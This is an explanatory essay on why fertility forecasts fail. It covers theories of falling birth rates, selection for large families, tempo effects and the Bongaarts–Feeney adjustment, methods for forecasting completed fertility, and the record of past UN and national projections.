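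Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider three popular explanations for falling fertility. They think smartphones, by replacing time that people used to spend together, speed up the fall more than they cause it. The effect of house prices is ambiguous, because higher prices make renters poorer and owners richer. This leaves changes in preferences and norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction". Their own conjecture is that modernity itself lowers fertility. In a society of large organisations and formal credentials, a third child is expensive, childlessness has few drawbacks, and women's position outside the home has advanced further than men's contribution inside it. On this view, low fertility has spread to countries that are still poor because this way of life has spread there.

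Part of their argument is that children come in whole numbers, so a few changed decisions can change the average a lot. The table shows an invented distribution of 100 women by lifetime number of children, before and after a change of the kind the conjecture describes.

| Children | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 41 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
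| Average | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The second column differs from the first in two ways. Twelve of the women with three children and 4 of those with four stop at two instead, which removes 20 children. Another 15 women who would have had two have none, which removes 30 more. The average drops from 1.8 to 1.3, yet 69 of the 100 women have as many children as before, and the two-child family is just as common. An observer would see no great change in what a normal family is.

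The assumed rise in childlessness is plausible. Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi (2026), in *The Economics of Childlessness*, calculate the share of women who would remain childless if one year's first-birth rates at each age continued. The share is about a quarter in several Western countries, more than a third in Finland, Japan and Spain, and 45 per cent in South Korea. Childlessness this common would make it hard for fertility to return to replacement. If 15 per cent of women are childless, mothers must average 2.5 children for the TFR to be 2.1. At 30 per cent they must average 3.0, and at 45 per cent 3.8.

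However, if 31 women in 100 can bring the average down by half a child, 31 in 100 can also bring it back up. The fact that women have children in whole numbers explains why fertility is so sensitive, but the prediction of lasting decline depends on the argument's other claim, that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1.

That half is harder to test. A way of life that was already in place cannot by itself explain a later change, and Finland had large organisations and formal credentials as much in 2010, when its TFR was 1.86, as in 2023, when it was 1.28. Smartphones might fill this gap if they do speed up the fall, but then they would account for much of it. The statistical result is also hard to interpret. If nearly every country's fertility is drifting downwards, it is difficult to distinguish 219 separate national declines from one steady, shared decline. One common cause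 suggested on the economist's blog Marginal Revolution is birth control, working with long lags.

Unlike the previous accounts, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick give numbers for the fertility they expect. They predict a small rebound as postponed births arrive, but not much more without a large change in society. Fertility is likely to remain near 1 in East Asia and around 1.2 in Latin America, and might hold near 1.5 in Northern Europe. They expect only very religious societies to sustain 1.8. They call this a best guess and say they do not know whether fertility will recover.

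### Selection of high-fertility families and groups

None of these accounts includes the fact that the next generation comes disproportionately from large families. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average mother has two children, but the average child grows up in a family of 2.5 children, because three of the four children are in the larger family. If children resemble their parents even slightly in how many children they have, fertility will tend to rise.

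Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, build a forecast on this. They take from animal breeding the standard equation for the effect of selection:

change in fertility over a generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the number of children in the average child's family, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation in family size due to genetic differences. Twin and family studies in modern populations usually estimate heritability at between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births are independent random events. For a Poisson distribution θ equals f + 1, so the gap in brackets is always 1 and fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years, whatever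 its starting level.

An increase of 0.05 in the TFR every five years substantially changes a projection to 2100. Europe's TFR was about 1.6 in 2010–15, and seventeen such increases bring it to 2.45, almost exactly the median of 2.46 that Collins and Page report for the end of the century. The UN's model at the time, which they modified, gave 1.83. For the world, they project a TFR of 2.21 instead of 1.82, and a population in 2100 of 12.4 billion and still growing, instead of 11.3 billion.

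The Poisson assumption probably makes selection look too fast. Families in low-fertility countries cluster at two children, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. In the "before" column of the table above, θ is 2.44 and f is 1.8, so the rise would be 0.3 × (2.44 − 1.8), or 0.19 per generation.

A bigger weakness is that other influences on fertility can outweigh selection. Collins and Page assume no new shocks or lifestyles that lower fertility, and they acknowledge that the past could be read as a series of such shocks. Collins (2013), in *Fertility is going to go up*, had already presented the rise of the 2000s as the beginning of a broad increase towards above-replacement levels. Others had credited that rise to development, and it ended as Collins was making the prediction. This doesn't refute the mechanism, because selection could have been raising Finland's fertility by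 0.05 every five years without anyone noticing it during a fall of 0.58 in thirteen years.

Culture can raise fertility as genes can, and faster, if the children of a group with large families stay in that group. Suppose that 95 per cent of women have a TFR of 1.4 and 5 per cent belong to a group with a TFR of 5.0. With replacement at 2.09, each generation of the majority is 0.67 times the size of the last, and each generation of the minority is 2.39 times the size of the last. The next table starts with 100 women and shows two cases. In the first, every daughter stays in her mother's group. In the second, only 60 per cent of the minority's daughters stay, the others adopt the majority's fertility, and nobody joins the minority from the majority.

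| Generation | Women (all stay) | Minority's share (all stay) | Women (60% stay) | Minority's share (60% stay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| 1 | 76 | 16% | 76 | 9% |
| 2 | 71 | 40% | 63 | 16% |
| 3 | 97 | 71% | 60 | 25% |

If the high-fertility minority retains all its daughters, it becomes a large majority after three generations, or about ninety years, and the TFR of the whole population rises from 1.58 to 3.94. If it retains 60 per cent of them, it makes up a quarter of a much smaller population after the same period, and its share would never pass 44 per cent because so many of its daughters join the rest of the population. The overall TFR still reaches 2.29 by the third generation, and the population then begins to grow, though later than it would with full retention.

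What would prevent it follows from a condition in Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. When nobody joins from outside, the high-fertility group shrinks if

share of daughters who stay × daughters per woman < 1

In the example, 0.6 × 2.39 is 1.43, so the group grows, and it would do so as long as more than 42 per cent of daughters stayed. But 5.0 is a very high TFR. At 3.0, the group would need to keep 70 per cent of its daughters to avoid shrinking, and if it kept 60 per cent it would shrink by 14 per cent each generation. Letting outsiders join does not guarantee growth either. Arenberg and colleagues give a case in which high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and others have 0.33, with 80 per cent of the first group's daughters staying and 25 per cent of the second's joining. This population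 shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation, even though mothers and daughters resemble each other closely.

The evidence they assemble suggests that both parts of the condition are becoming harder to meet. In 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, women born more recently had fewer children by the age of 30. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and town or country, fertility was falling in all 16. In the United States, women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s, among both the religious and the non-religious. The share of Americans calling themselves religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. Religious Americans have more children, so that share should have risen if all their children had stayed religious.

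*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model in which parents also put effort into passing on their identity. In its simulations, groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) points out that the simulated American population grows when it is divided by religion but shrinks when it is divided by race. The religious version uses completed fertility, which reflects births over the past few decades, while the racial version uses the much lower TFR of 2023. The religious figures include 3.4 children for Mormons and 2.4 for Muslims. By the simple condition above, and with no converts, Mormons would need to keep 61 per cent of their daughters and Muslims 87 per cent to avoid shrinking, and more if their fertility falls further.

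New lifestyles can also keep average fertility low. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, model low fertility as a lifestyle that people pick up from others as well as from their parents. Over time, people who resist it become more numerous and fertility recovers, but it can stay low if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. The prediction of recovery therefore depends on how fast they appear, which no demographic model can supply.

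### What a trend line assumes

Anyone who extends a line through past fertility rates is choosing among these accounts, usually without saying so. Finland's TFR fell by about 0.045 a year between 2010 and 2023. At that pace, it would be 0.6 in 2038 and reach zero around 2052. That is absurd, so a forecaster has to bend the line somewhere, but the thirteen years of data don't show where. Bending it late assumes either the trap or further change in values. Holding it flat at 1.28 assumes that whatever lowered fertility will neither lower it further nor reverse. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's 1.5 for Northern Europe requires a modest rise from postponed births. Selection at Collins and Page's pace would give 1.43 by 2038, and a renewed link between fertility and development could take Finland back towards 1.86.

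The forecast horizon also matters, because several mechanisms could operate at once and at different speeds. Selection adds 0.15 to the fertility rate in fifteen years, less than many countries have recently lost in five, but over a century it could outweigh everything else. A forecaster can reasonably leave it out of a projection to 2040, but not out of one to 2140.

Statistical methods that don't name a theory still implicitly choose one. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* uses the histories of many countries to estimate how fertility tends to change next, given its current level and recent path. For 2038 it projects a modest rise where fertility is lowest and a continued fall in populations just above 1.5, so that very low fertility becomes more common without becoming much lower. This assumes that countries will respond to low fertility as earlier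 ones did. The paper warns that the projected rise may be optimistic because few past recoveries have lasted.

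## Why can a year's fertility rate misstate how many children people will have?

A year's TFR depends on when women have children as well as how many they have. If women have children at later ages than earlier generations did, some births move from this year to later years, and this year's TFR falls even if each woman eventually has as many children as before. This tempo effect matters for forecasting because it should end once women stop postponing births further, whereas a drop caused by smaller families may last.

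### How delay lowers the yearly rate

In a simplified example, women average 1.5 children and all have them at the same age. In 2000 that age is 28, so the mothers are women born in 1972. If the age stays at 28, the mothers in 2010 are women born in 1982. Women from ten birth years have their children over ten calendar years, so the total fertility rate (TFR) stays at 1.5.

Now suppose the age at childbirth rises steadily from 28 to 30 over the decade. The mothers of 2010 are the women born in 1980. Women from only eight birth years have their children in those ten calendar years, so the TFR is 8/10 × 1.5, or 1.2, even though no woman has fewer children.

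If the age at which women have children then rises by only one year over the next decade, women from nine birth years have their children in those ten years, and the TFR rises to 1.35. If the age stops rising, the TFR returns to 1.5. It doesn't go above 1.5 to make up for the missing births, because that would require the age to fall.

The size of the effect therefore depends on how fast the age at birth is rising, and a high but steady age causes no distortion. Bongaarts and Sobotka, in *Demographic explanation for the recent rise in European fertility*, simulate a long period in which women delay first births but 90 per cent still eventually have a first child. The average age at first birth rises from 25 to 30 between 1965 and 2015. The yearly rate of first births falls from 0.9 per woman to 0.62 in 1990, when the average age is rising fastest, by 0.31 years per year, and returns to 0.9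 by 2015.

Real delays have been about as large. In most European countries, the average age at first birth rose from between 22 and 25 around 1970 to between 27 and 29 by 2008. In *Fertility postponement is not a universal correlate of fertility decline*, Spoorenberg and Skirbekk report that women aged 30 or over had more than a third of the world's births in 2023, up from a quarter in 1990.

### The Bongaarts–Feeney adjustment

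Bongaarts and Feeney (1998), in *On the quantum and tempo of fertility*, proposed a simple way to remove the tempo effect. For each birth order (first children, second children and so on):

adjusted TFR = observed TFR / (1 − r)

Here r is the number of years by which mothers' average age at births of that order rises during one calendar year. Adding up the results for all birth orders gives the country's adjusted TFR.

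In the imaginary country, the age at birth rose by 0.2 years per year and the observed rate was 1.2, so the adjusted rate is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. If that annual increase slows to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the observed rate becomes 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35. A forecaster who extrapolated the rise from 1.2 to 1.35 would badly overestimate future rates, because the end of delay can add only another 0.15.

The calculation treats each birth order separately because a change in family size can by itself alter mothers' average age at birth. Suppose that women have first children at 28 on average, second children at 31 and third children at 34. If 100 women have 80 first, 60 second and 20 third children, the average age at all births is 29.9. Without the third births it drops to 29.3, although nobody has had a child earlier. Combining all births in one formula would make it look as if women were having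 children sooner.

Bongaarts and Feeney applied the adjustment to the United States and concluded that concern about below-replacement fertility over the previous 25 years had been largely misplaced, because underlying fertility had stayed very close to two children per woman. They also attributed most of Taiwan's below-replacement fertility since the mid-1980s to delay. That may have been right at the time, but it did not show how fertility would change later. Taiwan's TFR has since fallen to 0.86. For delay alone to reduce an underlying rate of 2.0 to that level, the average age at birth would have to rise by nearly seven months every year.

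### Objections to the adjustment

The formula assumes that women of all ages delay births equally, so that the age pattern of first births, for example, shifts to later ages without changing shape. Bongaarts and Sobotka checked this by measuring how widely births were spread around the average age in four countries. The spread hardly changed in the Netherlands and Sweden but changed considerably in the Czech Republic and Spain, in Spain partly because immigrants had children young. They regard the assumption as usually a good enough approximation.

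Marion Burkimsher, of the University of Lausanne, describes a situation in which the formula that adjusts a year's fertility rate for delayed births may overcorrect. When women who put off a first birth have one in their late thirties, these births raise the average age at first birth. Delay then appears to speed up just as the postponed children are arriving, so the formula adjusts for too much delay.

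The adjusted rate is also volatile, because r is a small difference between two yearly averages. With an observed TFR of 1.2, increasing r from 0.20 to 0.25, or less than three weeks in mothers' average age, raises the adjusted rate from 1.5 to 1.6. In Spain and Sweden, the adjusted rate for first births has sometimes exceeded one per woman, which is impossible for any real group of women. Averaging over five years removes most of the noise but leaves no figure for the latest years, which interest forecasters most.

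Bongaarts and Sobotka prefer a newer version of the adjustment, which also accounts for how many children women already have. For instance, it calculates the rate of first births among childless women instead of all women. Its results are much steadier from year to year.

A more basic objection is that postponed births may never happen. A woman who puts off having a child from 28 to 36 may separate from her partner, change her mind or be unable to conceive. Kohler and Ortega, in *Tempo-Adjusted Period Parity Progression Measures, Fertility Postponement and Completed Cohort Fertility*, add that delay makes second and third children less likely, because women are then considering them at ages when few have another child.

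Bongaarts and Sobotka reply that the adjusted rate estimates what a year's TFR would have been if the average age at which women gave birth had not changed that year, and that it is not meant to predict any cohort's completed fertility. This defence is fair, but it removes much of the measure's appeal, since most people who look at a fertility rate want to know how many children women will have.

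The adjusted rates came close to the completed fertility of women born in the 1960s. Bongaarts and Sobotka compared these women's completed fertility in four countries with the yearly rates from when the women were at the average age of childbearing. The ordinary TFR was off by 14.3 per cent on average, the original adjustment by 2.6 per cent and the newer one by 1.8 per cent. In Spain the ordinary TFR was off by 25 per cent and the newer adjustment by 2.7 per cent. But completed fertility was changing slowly for these women, which is when the adjustment should work best.

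The unadjusted rate is still the right one for some purposes. Japan's TFR dropped by 27 per cent in 1966 because many couples avoided having a child in a year that, according to folk astrology, was unlucky for girls. We can infer almost nothing from the drop about how many children those couples eventually had, but maternity wards were emptier that year and school classes were smaller six years later.

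### The European rise of the 2000s

Between 1998 and 2008, fertility rose across Europe for the first time since the 1960s. The average TFR rose from 1.37 in 1999 to 1.56 in 2008, and the number of countries below 1.3 fell from 16 in 2002 to one in 2008. Some demographers attributed the rise to economic and social development. Bongaarts and Sobotka thought it happened mostly because women were postponing births less quickly than before.

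To test this, they measured how much each country's TFR had risen since its low point and how much of that rise disappeared after adjustment. The next table gives the share of each rise that they attribute to the slowing postponement of births.

| Country | Period | Rise in TFR | Share due to slowing delay, original adjustment | Share due to slowing delay, newer adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
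| Czech Republic | 1999–2008 | 0.37 | 56% | 100% |
| Sweden | 1999–2006 | 0.35 | 14% | 69% |
| Estonia | 1998–2006 | 0.26 | 3% | 57% |
| Russia | 1999–2007 | 0.25 | 41% | 71% |
| Spain | 1998–2007 | 0.24 | 93% | 100% |
| Netherlands | 1996–2003 | 0.22 | 24% | 85% |
| Finland | 1998–2007 | 0.14 | 13% | 82% |

A slowdown in the postponement of births explains more than half of the rise in every country in the table under the newer adjustment, but very little of it in Estonia, Finland and Sweden under the original one. So the conclusion that Europeans were having hardly any more children than before depends on which adjustment is better.

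Bongaarts and Sobotka choose the newer version mainly because it comes closer to completed fertility. In Sweden the newer version was off by 1.8 per cent and the original by 5.3 per cent, so their reading of the Swedish rise is well supported. In the Czech Republic the original came closer, though they could check only women born in two different years. The check did not include Estonia, Finland or Russia. The Spanish result is the most secure, because under both versions nearly all of the rise comes from a slowdown in the postponement of births.

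Burkimsher also finds that the European recovery came mainly from a strong rise in births at later ages, as one would expect if women were having the children they had postponed. But in some countries women were also having more children over their lives.

If the TFR rose mostly because women stopped delaying births to ever later ages, the rise would end near the average number of children women have over their lifetimes. The European Union's TFR was 1.60 in 2008, while women born in 1968 were finishing childbearing with an average of about 1.74 children. Bongaarts and Sobotka expected the TFR to rise slowly towards that level after the recession, provided that family size did not change.

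### How demographers forecast completed fertility

A demographer forecasting the completed fertility of women who have just turned 35 counts the births they have already had and estimates only the rest.

The simplest method, called freezing rates, assumes that these women will have children at the same rates as older women did in the latest year. Suppose they have had an average of 1.10 children by their 35th birthday. If the latest yearly rates are 0.060 births per woman at each age from 35 to 39 and 0.012 at each age from 40 to 44, the first five years add 0.30 children per woman and the next five add 0.06, so the forecast is 1.46.

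Freezing the rates can make the forecast too low when births are moving to later ages, because the rates for women over 35 will probably be higher when today's younger women reach those ages. *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility* explains a method by Mikko Myrskylä, Joshua Goldstein and Alice Cheng that allows for this. The method extends the past five years' trend at each age for another five years, then freezes the rates. If the rates in the example have been rising by 0.002 a year at ages 35 to 39 and by 0.001 a year at ages 40 to 44, the women have another 0.33 children by 40 and 0.085 after that, which raises the forecast to 1.52.

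*New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world* (Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng, 2013) used this method to estimate completed fertility in 37 developed countries. In many of those with yearly rates around 1.5, estimated completed fertility was about 1.8 children per woman.

Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018), in *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, tested 20 forecasting methods on records from 29 countries. They withheld the data on births after a cutoff age, which they varied from 20 to 39, and compared each method's prediction of how many children women would have by age 40 with the actual number.

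Only four methods consistently beat freezing rates. Two were simple extrapolations, including the five-year one, and two were Bayesian methods, which combine a country's own data with patterns from other countries. The next table gives the errors of these top five methods as a percentage of actual fertility at age 40.

| Method | Average error | Half of errors below | 90% of errors below |
|---|---|---|---|
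| Five-year extrapolation (Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng) | 2.9% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| Bayesian (Schmertmann and others) | 2.7% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Extrapolation (de Beer) | 2.9% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Bayesian (Ševčíková and others) | 2.4% | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Freezing rates | 3.3% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

For women who end up with 1.8 children, an error of 3.3 per cent is 0.06 children. Some of the more elaborate methods had average errors of 10 to 15 per cent. Most of these fitted a mathematical curve to women's births by age without using the trend over time or the experience of other countries.

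The averages look good partly because they include women of 38 or 39, who have few births left to predict. Simple extrapolation was up to 40 per cent more accurate than freezing for women over 30, but mostly no better for women under 25, for whom one of the Bayesian methods did well.

The methods did worse at estimating uncertainty. Eight of the 20 gave a range as well as a central forecast, and six of those ranges were much too narrow.

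All of the best methods made large errors when fertility changed abruptly, as in eastern Germany, where births collapsed after reunification in 1990, and Algeria, where fertility fell from over eight children per woman in the 1970s to about two in the 2000s. The data also ended in 2013, so the test included only women born by about 1973. The youngest were already about 37 when fertility began to fall in many rich countries around 2010. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the methods work for women who were young during that fall.

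### The Nordic fall after 2010

In contrast to the European rise, TFRs in the Nordic countries fell by more than a quarter after 2010, and the hope was that women were only postponing births. Finland's TFR fell from 1.86 in 2010 to 1.28 in 2023. If the average age at birth was not rising in 2010, it would have to have been rising by 0.31 years per year in 2023 for delay alone to explain this fall. That is as fast as at the steepest point of Bongaarts and Sobotka's simulation.

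*Not Just Later, but Fewer* (Hellstrand and colleagues, 2021) uses comparable data from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden to distinguish delayed births from smaller families. Most of the fall in fertility was in first births, which is compatible with delay. But rates fell at all ages from 15 to the mid-thirties. If women had only been delaying births, rates in the early thirties should have risen, as they had fairly steadily between 1980 and 2010.

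Hellstrand and colleagues concluded that delay explained only part of the fall. They forecast that completed fertility would decline from an average of 2.0 children for Nordic women born in 1970 to about 1.8 for those born in the late 1980s. Their forecast was lowest for Finland, at under 1.6, and showed a slower decline in Denmark and Sweden.

These forecasts could still prove somewhat too low if women have unusually many children in their late thirties and forties. However, a woman born in 1988 turns 38 in 2026, so there is little time left for a large recovery. The forecasts that Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng published in 2013 showed no decline in Finland because they extended trends from before the fall.

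Completed fertility was set to fall by about a tenth across the region, much less than the TFR, so the yearly rates exaggerated a real decline in family size. But women born in the late 1980s had some of their children before rates reached their lowest levels. If rates stay low, women born in the late 1990s, who had no such earlier period, will have even smaller families.

### Recent figures on completed fertility

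Completed fertility, the number of children women end up having, usually changes slowly. In *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025) used the UN's figures to calculate it for women born between 1935 and 2055 in every country. They found that ups and downs in yearly rates often had little effect on completed fertility and never changed it suddenly.

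This is partly arithmetic. If every woman's chance of having a child halved for one year, the TFR would halve too, but a woman at the peak age would have only about 0.06 fewer children on average, even if she never made up for it. If the fall lasted fifteen years, the losses would accumulate. For women born after the mid-1970s, the calculations also depend at least partly on the UN's projections, so the apparent stability among younger women is not independent evidence that their family sizes won't fall.

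In the United Kingdom, the average number of children per woman fell slowly, from 2.22 for women born in 1945 to 1.90 for women born in 1975, according to the Office for National Statistics. Women born in 1995 have had fewer children so far than earlier generations had by the same age, and it is too early to know whether they will catch up.

ONS's *Fertility for those born in different years, England and Wales* gives a peak average of 2.42 children for women born in 1934 and 1935, and an average of 1.95 for women born in 1979. It projects 1.48 for those born in 2008. The 1979 figure is based almost entirely on actual births, since these women turned 45 in 2024. Women born in 2008 turn 18 in 2026, so nearly all the births in their figure are assumed.

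In Latin America, completed fertility had already fallen substantially before the most recent declines in the TFR. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline*, by Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, compares women born in the mid-1950s with women born in the mid-1970s and finds that the younger group had considerably fewer children and had them later. The fall in yearly rates between 2000 and 2022 came mostly from younger and less educated women. The younger women may still have more children, so their completed fertility is less certain than that of the women born in the 1970s.

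Kishenin, Zinina and Maksimova (2024), in *The intensity of fertility decline is increasing worldwide*, applied the Bongaarts–Feeney adjustment to more than 200 countries and territories for 2020 to 2025. They conclude that in countries further along in the demographic transition, the recent fall partly reflects delayed births and partly a real decline in childbearing. This agrees with the Nordic evidence, but the figures for individual countries deserve caution because the data come from a database compiled in early 2024, so the latest years are projections. The adjustment is also sensitive to small errors in mothers' average age at birth, even where registers record every birth.

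## How accurate were earlier forecasts for low-fertility countries?

Forecasts of completed fertility for women of 35 are rarely far off, because these women have already had most of their children. A population forecast must also cover girls still at school and, after a few decades, women not yet born. Nearly all official forecasters use the cohort-component method. They start with the number of people of each age and sex, apply assumed death rates to find how many survive to the next year, apply assumed birth rates to the women of each age, add net migration, and repeat. Apart from errors in the starting figures, any error comes from the assumed rates. Forecasters failed to anticipate the baby boom, the bust that followed it, and the fall in birth rates after 2010.

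### Decline that did not come

In 1933 the TFR of England and Wales was about 1.7. At the death rates of the time, that would make each generation of women about three quarters the size of the one before. Two years later the demographer Enid Charles projected the population a century ahead. If fertility and mortality both kept falling as they had been, the population would shrink from about 40 million to fewer than 5 million by 2035. Charles also tried milder assumptions, including unchanged rates and a slight recovery, but none returned fertility to replacement. The 2021 census counted 59.6 million people in England and Wales.

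In the United States, Warren Thompson and P. K. Whelpton published several sets of population projections with different assumptions about fertility, mortality and immigration. In their central projection of the early 1940s, the population levelled off at a little over 160 million in the 1980s. The actual population passed that number in the mid-1950s, and the 1980 census counted 227 million.

Frank Notestein and colleagues made similar calculations for the League of Nations in 1944, extending the pre-war declines in fertility and mortality country by country. They expected the population of Europe, excluding the Soviet Union, to stop growing around 1960 at roughly 420 million. By 1970 it was about 460 million. The projection was too low even though it left out deaths from the Second World War, which should have made it too high.

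All of these projections failed mainly because of the baby boom. The American TFR rose from just over 2 in the 1930s to about 3.7 in 1957, and that of England and Wales reached 2.93 in 1964. *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) calls the boom the only sustained reversal of the fertility decline in developed economies, so the forecasters of the 1930s had no precedent for it. They usually presented their figures as projections rather than forecasts, but a set of projections is of limited use if the actual outcome lies outside all of them.

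### Growth that did not last

Forecasters then adjusted to the boom shortly before it ended. In 1967 the US Census Bureau published four projections, in which women would eventually have an average of 3.35, 3.10, 2.78 or 2.45 children. The yearly fertility rate had already dropped to about 2.6 children per woman, and it reached 1.74 in 1976. Women born in the early 1950s ended up with about two children each, fewer than in the lowest projection.

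That lowest projection nevertheless put the American population in 2000 at 283 million, close to the 281 million counted in that year's census. Fertility was lower and immigration higher than the Bureau had assumed, so the two errors offset each other. British projections were much less accurate. In the mid-1960s, official projections put the United Kingdom's population in 2000 at about 75 million, some 16 million too high. Keilman and Pham (2004), in *Empirical errors and predicted errors in fertility, mortality and migration forecasts*, note that some Western forecasts of the period predicted birth rates up to 80 per cent too high.

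Women had begun having children younger, and this tempo effect made the boom look larger than it was. The yearly rate in England and Wales reached 2.93, but no generation of women in the boom averaged more than 2.42 children. Part of the high yearly rate was bound to disappear once the average age at which women gave birth stopped falling.

In 1978 the political scientist William Ascher coined the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of keeping an assumption after the facts have changed. The habit is understandable, because when a rate leaves its trend, nobody can tell at first whether the change will last. Forecasters who wait for proof will make a few large errors instead of the many small ones that come from reacting to every fluctuation.

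### Recoveries that official forecasters expected

Since 1990, the usual error has been to expect low fertility to recover or at least stop falling. Japan's official population institute makes new projections after each census. The next table compares the TFR in each census year with the long-run TFR that the institute assumed in its central projection.

| Published | TFR in the census year | Long-run TFR assumed |
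|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1.54 (1990) | 1.80 |
| 1997 | 1.42 (1995) | 1.61 |
| 2002 | 1.36 (2000) | 1.39 |
| 2006 | 1.26 (2005) | 1.26 |
| 2012 | 1.39 (2010) | 1.35 |
| 2017 | 1.45 (2015) | 1.44 |
| 2023 | 1.33 (2020) | 1.36 |

In the 1990s the institute expected a substantial recovery in fertility, but the rate has stayed below 1.5 since 1995. From 2002 on, it always assumed a rate within 0.04 of the latest census-year rate, in effect forecasting no change. These later forecasts had smaller errors, but some were too low and others too high. The institute stopped assuming any recovery in 2006, just before fertility rose, and raised its assumption to 1.44 in 2017, just before fertility fell to about 1.2.

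The United Nations kept forecasting a recovery for longer. *Global Population Projections* (Duncan and Wilson 2004) examined the UN's 2000 revision, which assumed that fertility would settle at about 2.1 in most developing countries and move back towards replacement where it was already well below, with considerable increases in Hong Kong and Singapore. The UN assumed that China's rate would rise from 1.8 to 1.9 by 2010–15, but the rate later fell to about 1.0. It expected India's rate to fall until 2025 and then hold at 2.1, but the rate is now below that.

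Duncan and Wilson thought it "heroic" to assume an increase when nobody understood why fertility had dropped so far below replacement. Later UN projections drew similar objections. According to *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014), critics pointed out that national statistical agencies in some low-fertility countries projected lower rates than the UN did, and that neither a survey of experts nor people's own plans for children supported the increases the UN expected.

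### Five countries after 2010

The UN published revisions in 2010, 2012, 2015, 2017 and 2019. The next table shows what the UN generally expected for five countries in the revisions up to 2017, and what happened. The rates for 2010 and 2019 come from the UN's 2022 revision, and those for 2024 from its 2024 revision.

| Country | What the UN expected | TFR in 2010 | TFR in 2019 | TFR in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
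| Finland | A rise | 1.86 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| United States | A recovery | 1.93 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| China | A slow recovery | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| India | A slowing decline | 2.60 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| United Arab Emirates | A levelling off | 1.79 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

Each UN revision for Finland showed fertility starting near the latest recorded rate and then rising, while the actual rate kept falling. Only the 2019 revision included a slight further decline before the rise. Finland registers nearly every birth, so poor data can't explain these errors. In the United States, the decline paused briefly around 2015, and the UN projected a recovery from there.

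For China, the forecast of a slow recovery looked right for about two decades, until 2017. In 2019 the UN expected a TFR of about 1.7 for the early 2020s, but within four years the rate was about 1.0. The errors for India were much smaller. Its fertility fell smoothly, though the UN kept expecting the fall to slow sooner than it did.

Finland and the United Arab Emirates had some of the decade's steepest falls in fertility, so the UN's forecasts for them were almost certain to be too high. China, India and the United States are a fairer test because they were included in the table for their size, and the UN's forecasts for them were also too high.

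Some of the errors were already in the starting figures. Pielke's *Take the Under* quotes the columnist John Burn-Murdoch on Colombia, where births fell by 22 per cent in five years. At that pace, a birth count that is two years old is already about 10 per cent too high. Fernández-Villaverde, who updates a collection of official Latin American birth statistics every year for a class, first noticed in 2019 that the UN's figures were too high, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by the University of Pennsylvania. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that in 2026 Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found the same problem in Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines.

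### Repeating the forecasts for 144 populations

*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* avoids the problem of hand-picked countries by testing the statistical model behind the UN's current projections on 144 countries and territories. It runs the model as if the year were 1995, 2000 or 2006, using only data for the years up to then, and compares the 15-year forecasts with recorded fertility. The forecasts that the UN published at the time used other methods and less complete data, so the test measures how well the present approach would have worked, not how accurate those published forecasts were.

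The UN's model was off by a median of 0.17 children per woman. It was clearly more accurate than the simplest alternative, which was to continue each country's trend from the previous five to ten years. The median error was 9.0 per cent for the UN's model and 12.6 per cent for the continued trends, measured as a percentage of the average of the forecast and actual rates.

The direction of the errors varied with the starting fertility rate. In the 40 populations that started at least one of the forecasts below 1.5, the model's forecasts were too high by 0.08 on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years. The model also gave a range that should have contained the actual rate 80 per cent of the time, with 10 per cent of outcomes below it and 10 per cent above. Where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1, 19.6 per cent of outcomes fell below the range, and these made up most of the outcomes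 outside it. Where fertility started at or above replacement, the forecasts were too low by 0.09 on average.

Forecasts that very low fertility would rise were often correct, at least over 15 years. On average, fertility rose in populations that started below 1.5, and a simple linear model that predicted decline everywhere was wrong about them. The UN's model also did well for Romania, where fertility recovered strongly. But fertility in 2006 was lowest in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, all below 1.2. The UN's model and the researchers' own two models predicted increases in all four, and fertility fell in each.

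Most of these recoveries were temporary, however. Several peaked in 2015 or 2021, the years when the forecasts from 2000 and 2006 ended. Forecasts of a recovery would have looked less accurate if the test had ended a few years later.

### How large the errors are

Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, complained that population forecasters rarely report how accurate they expect their forecasts to be. Evaluations of past forecasts can give some idea of their likely accuracy.

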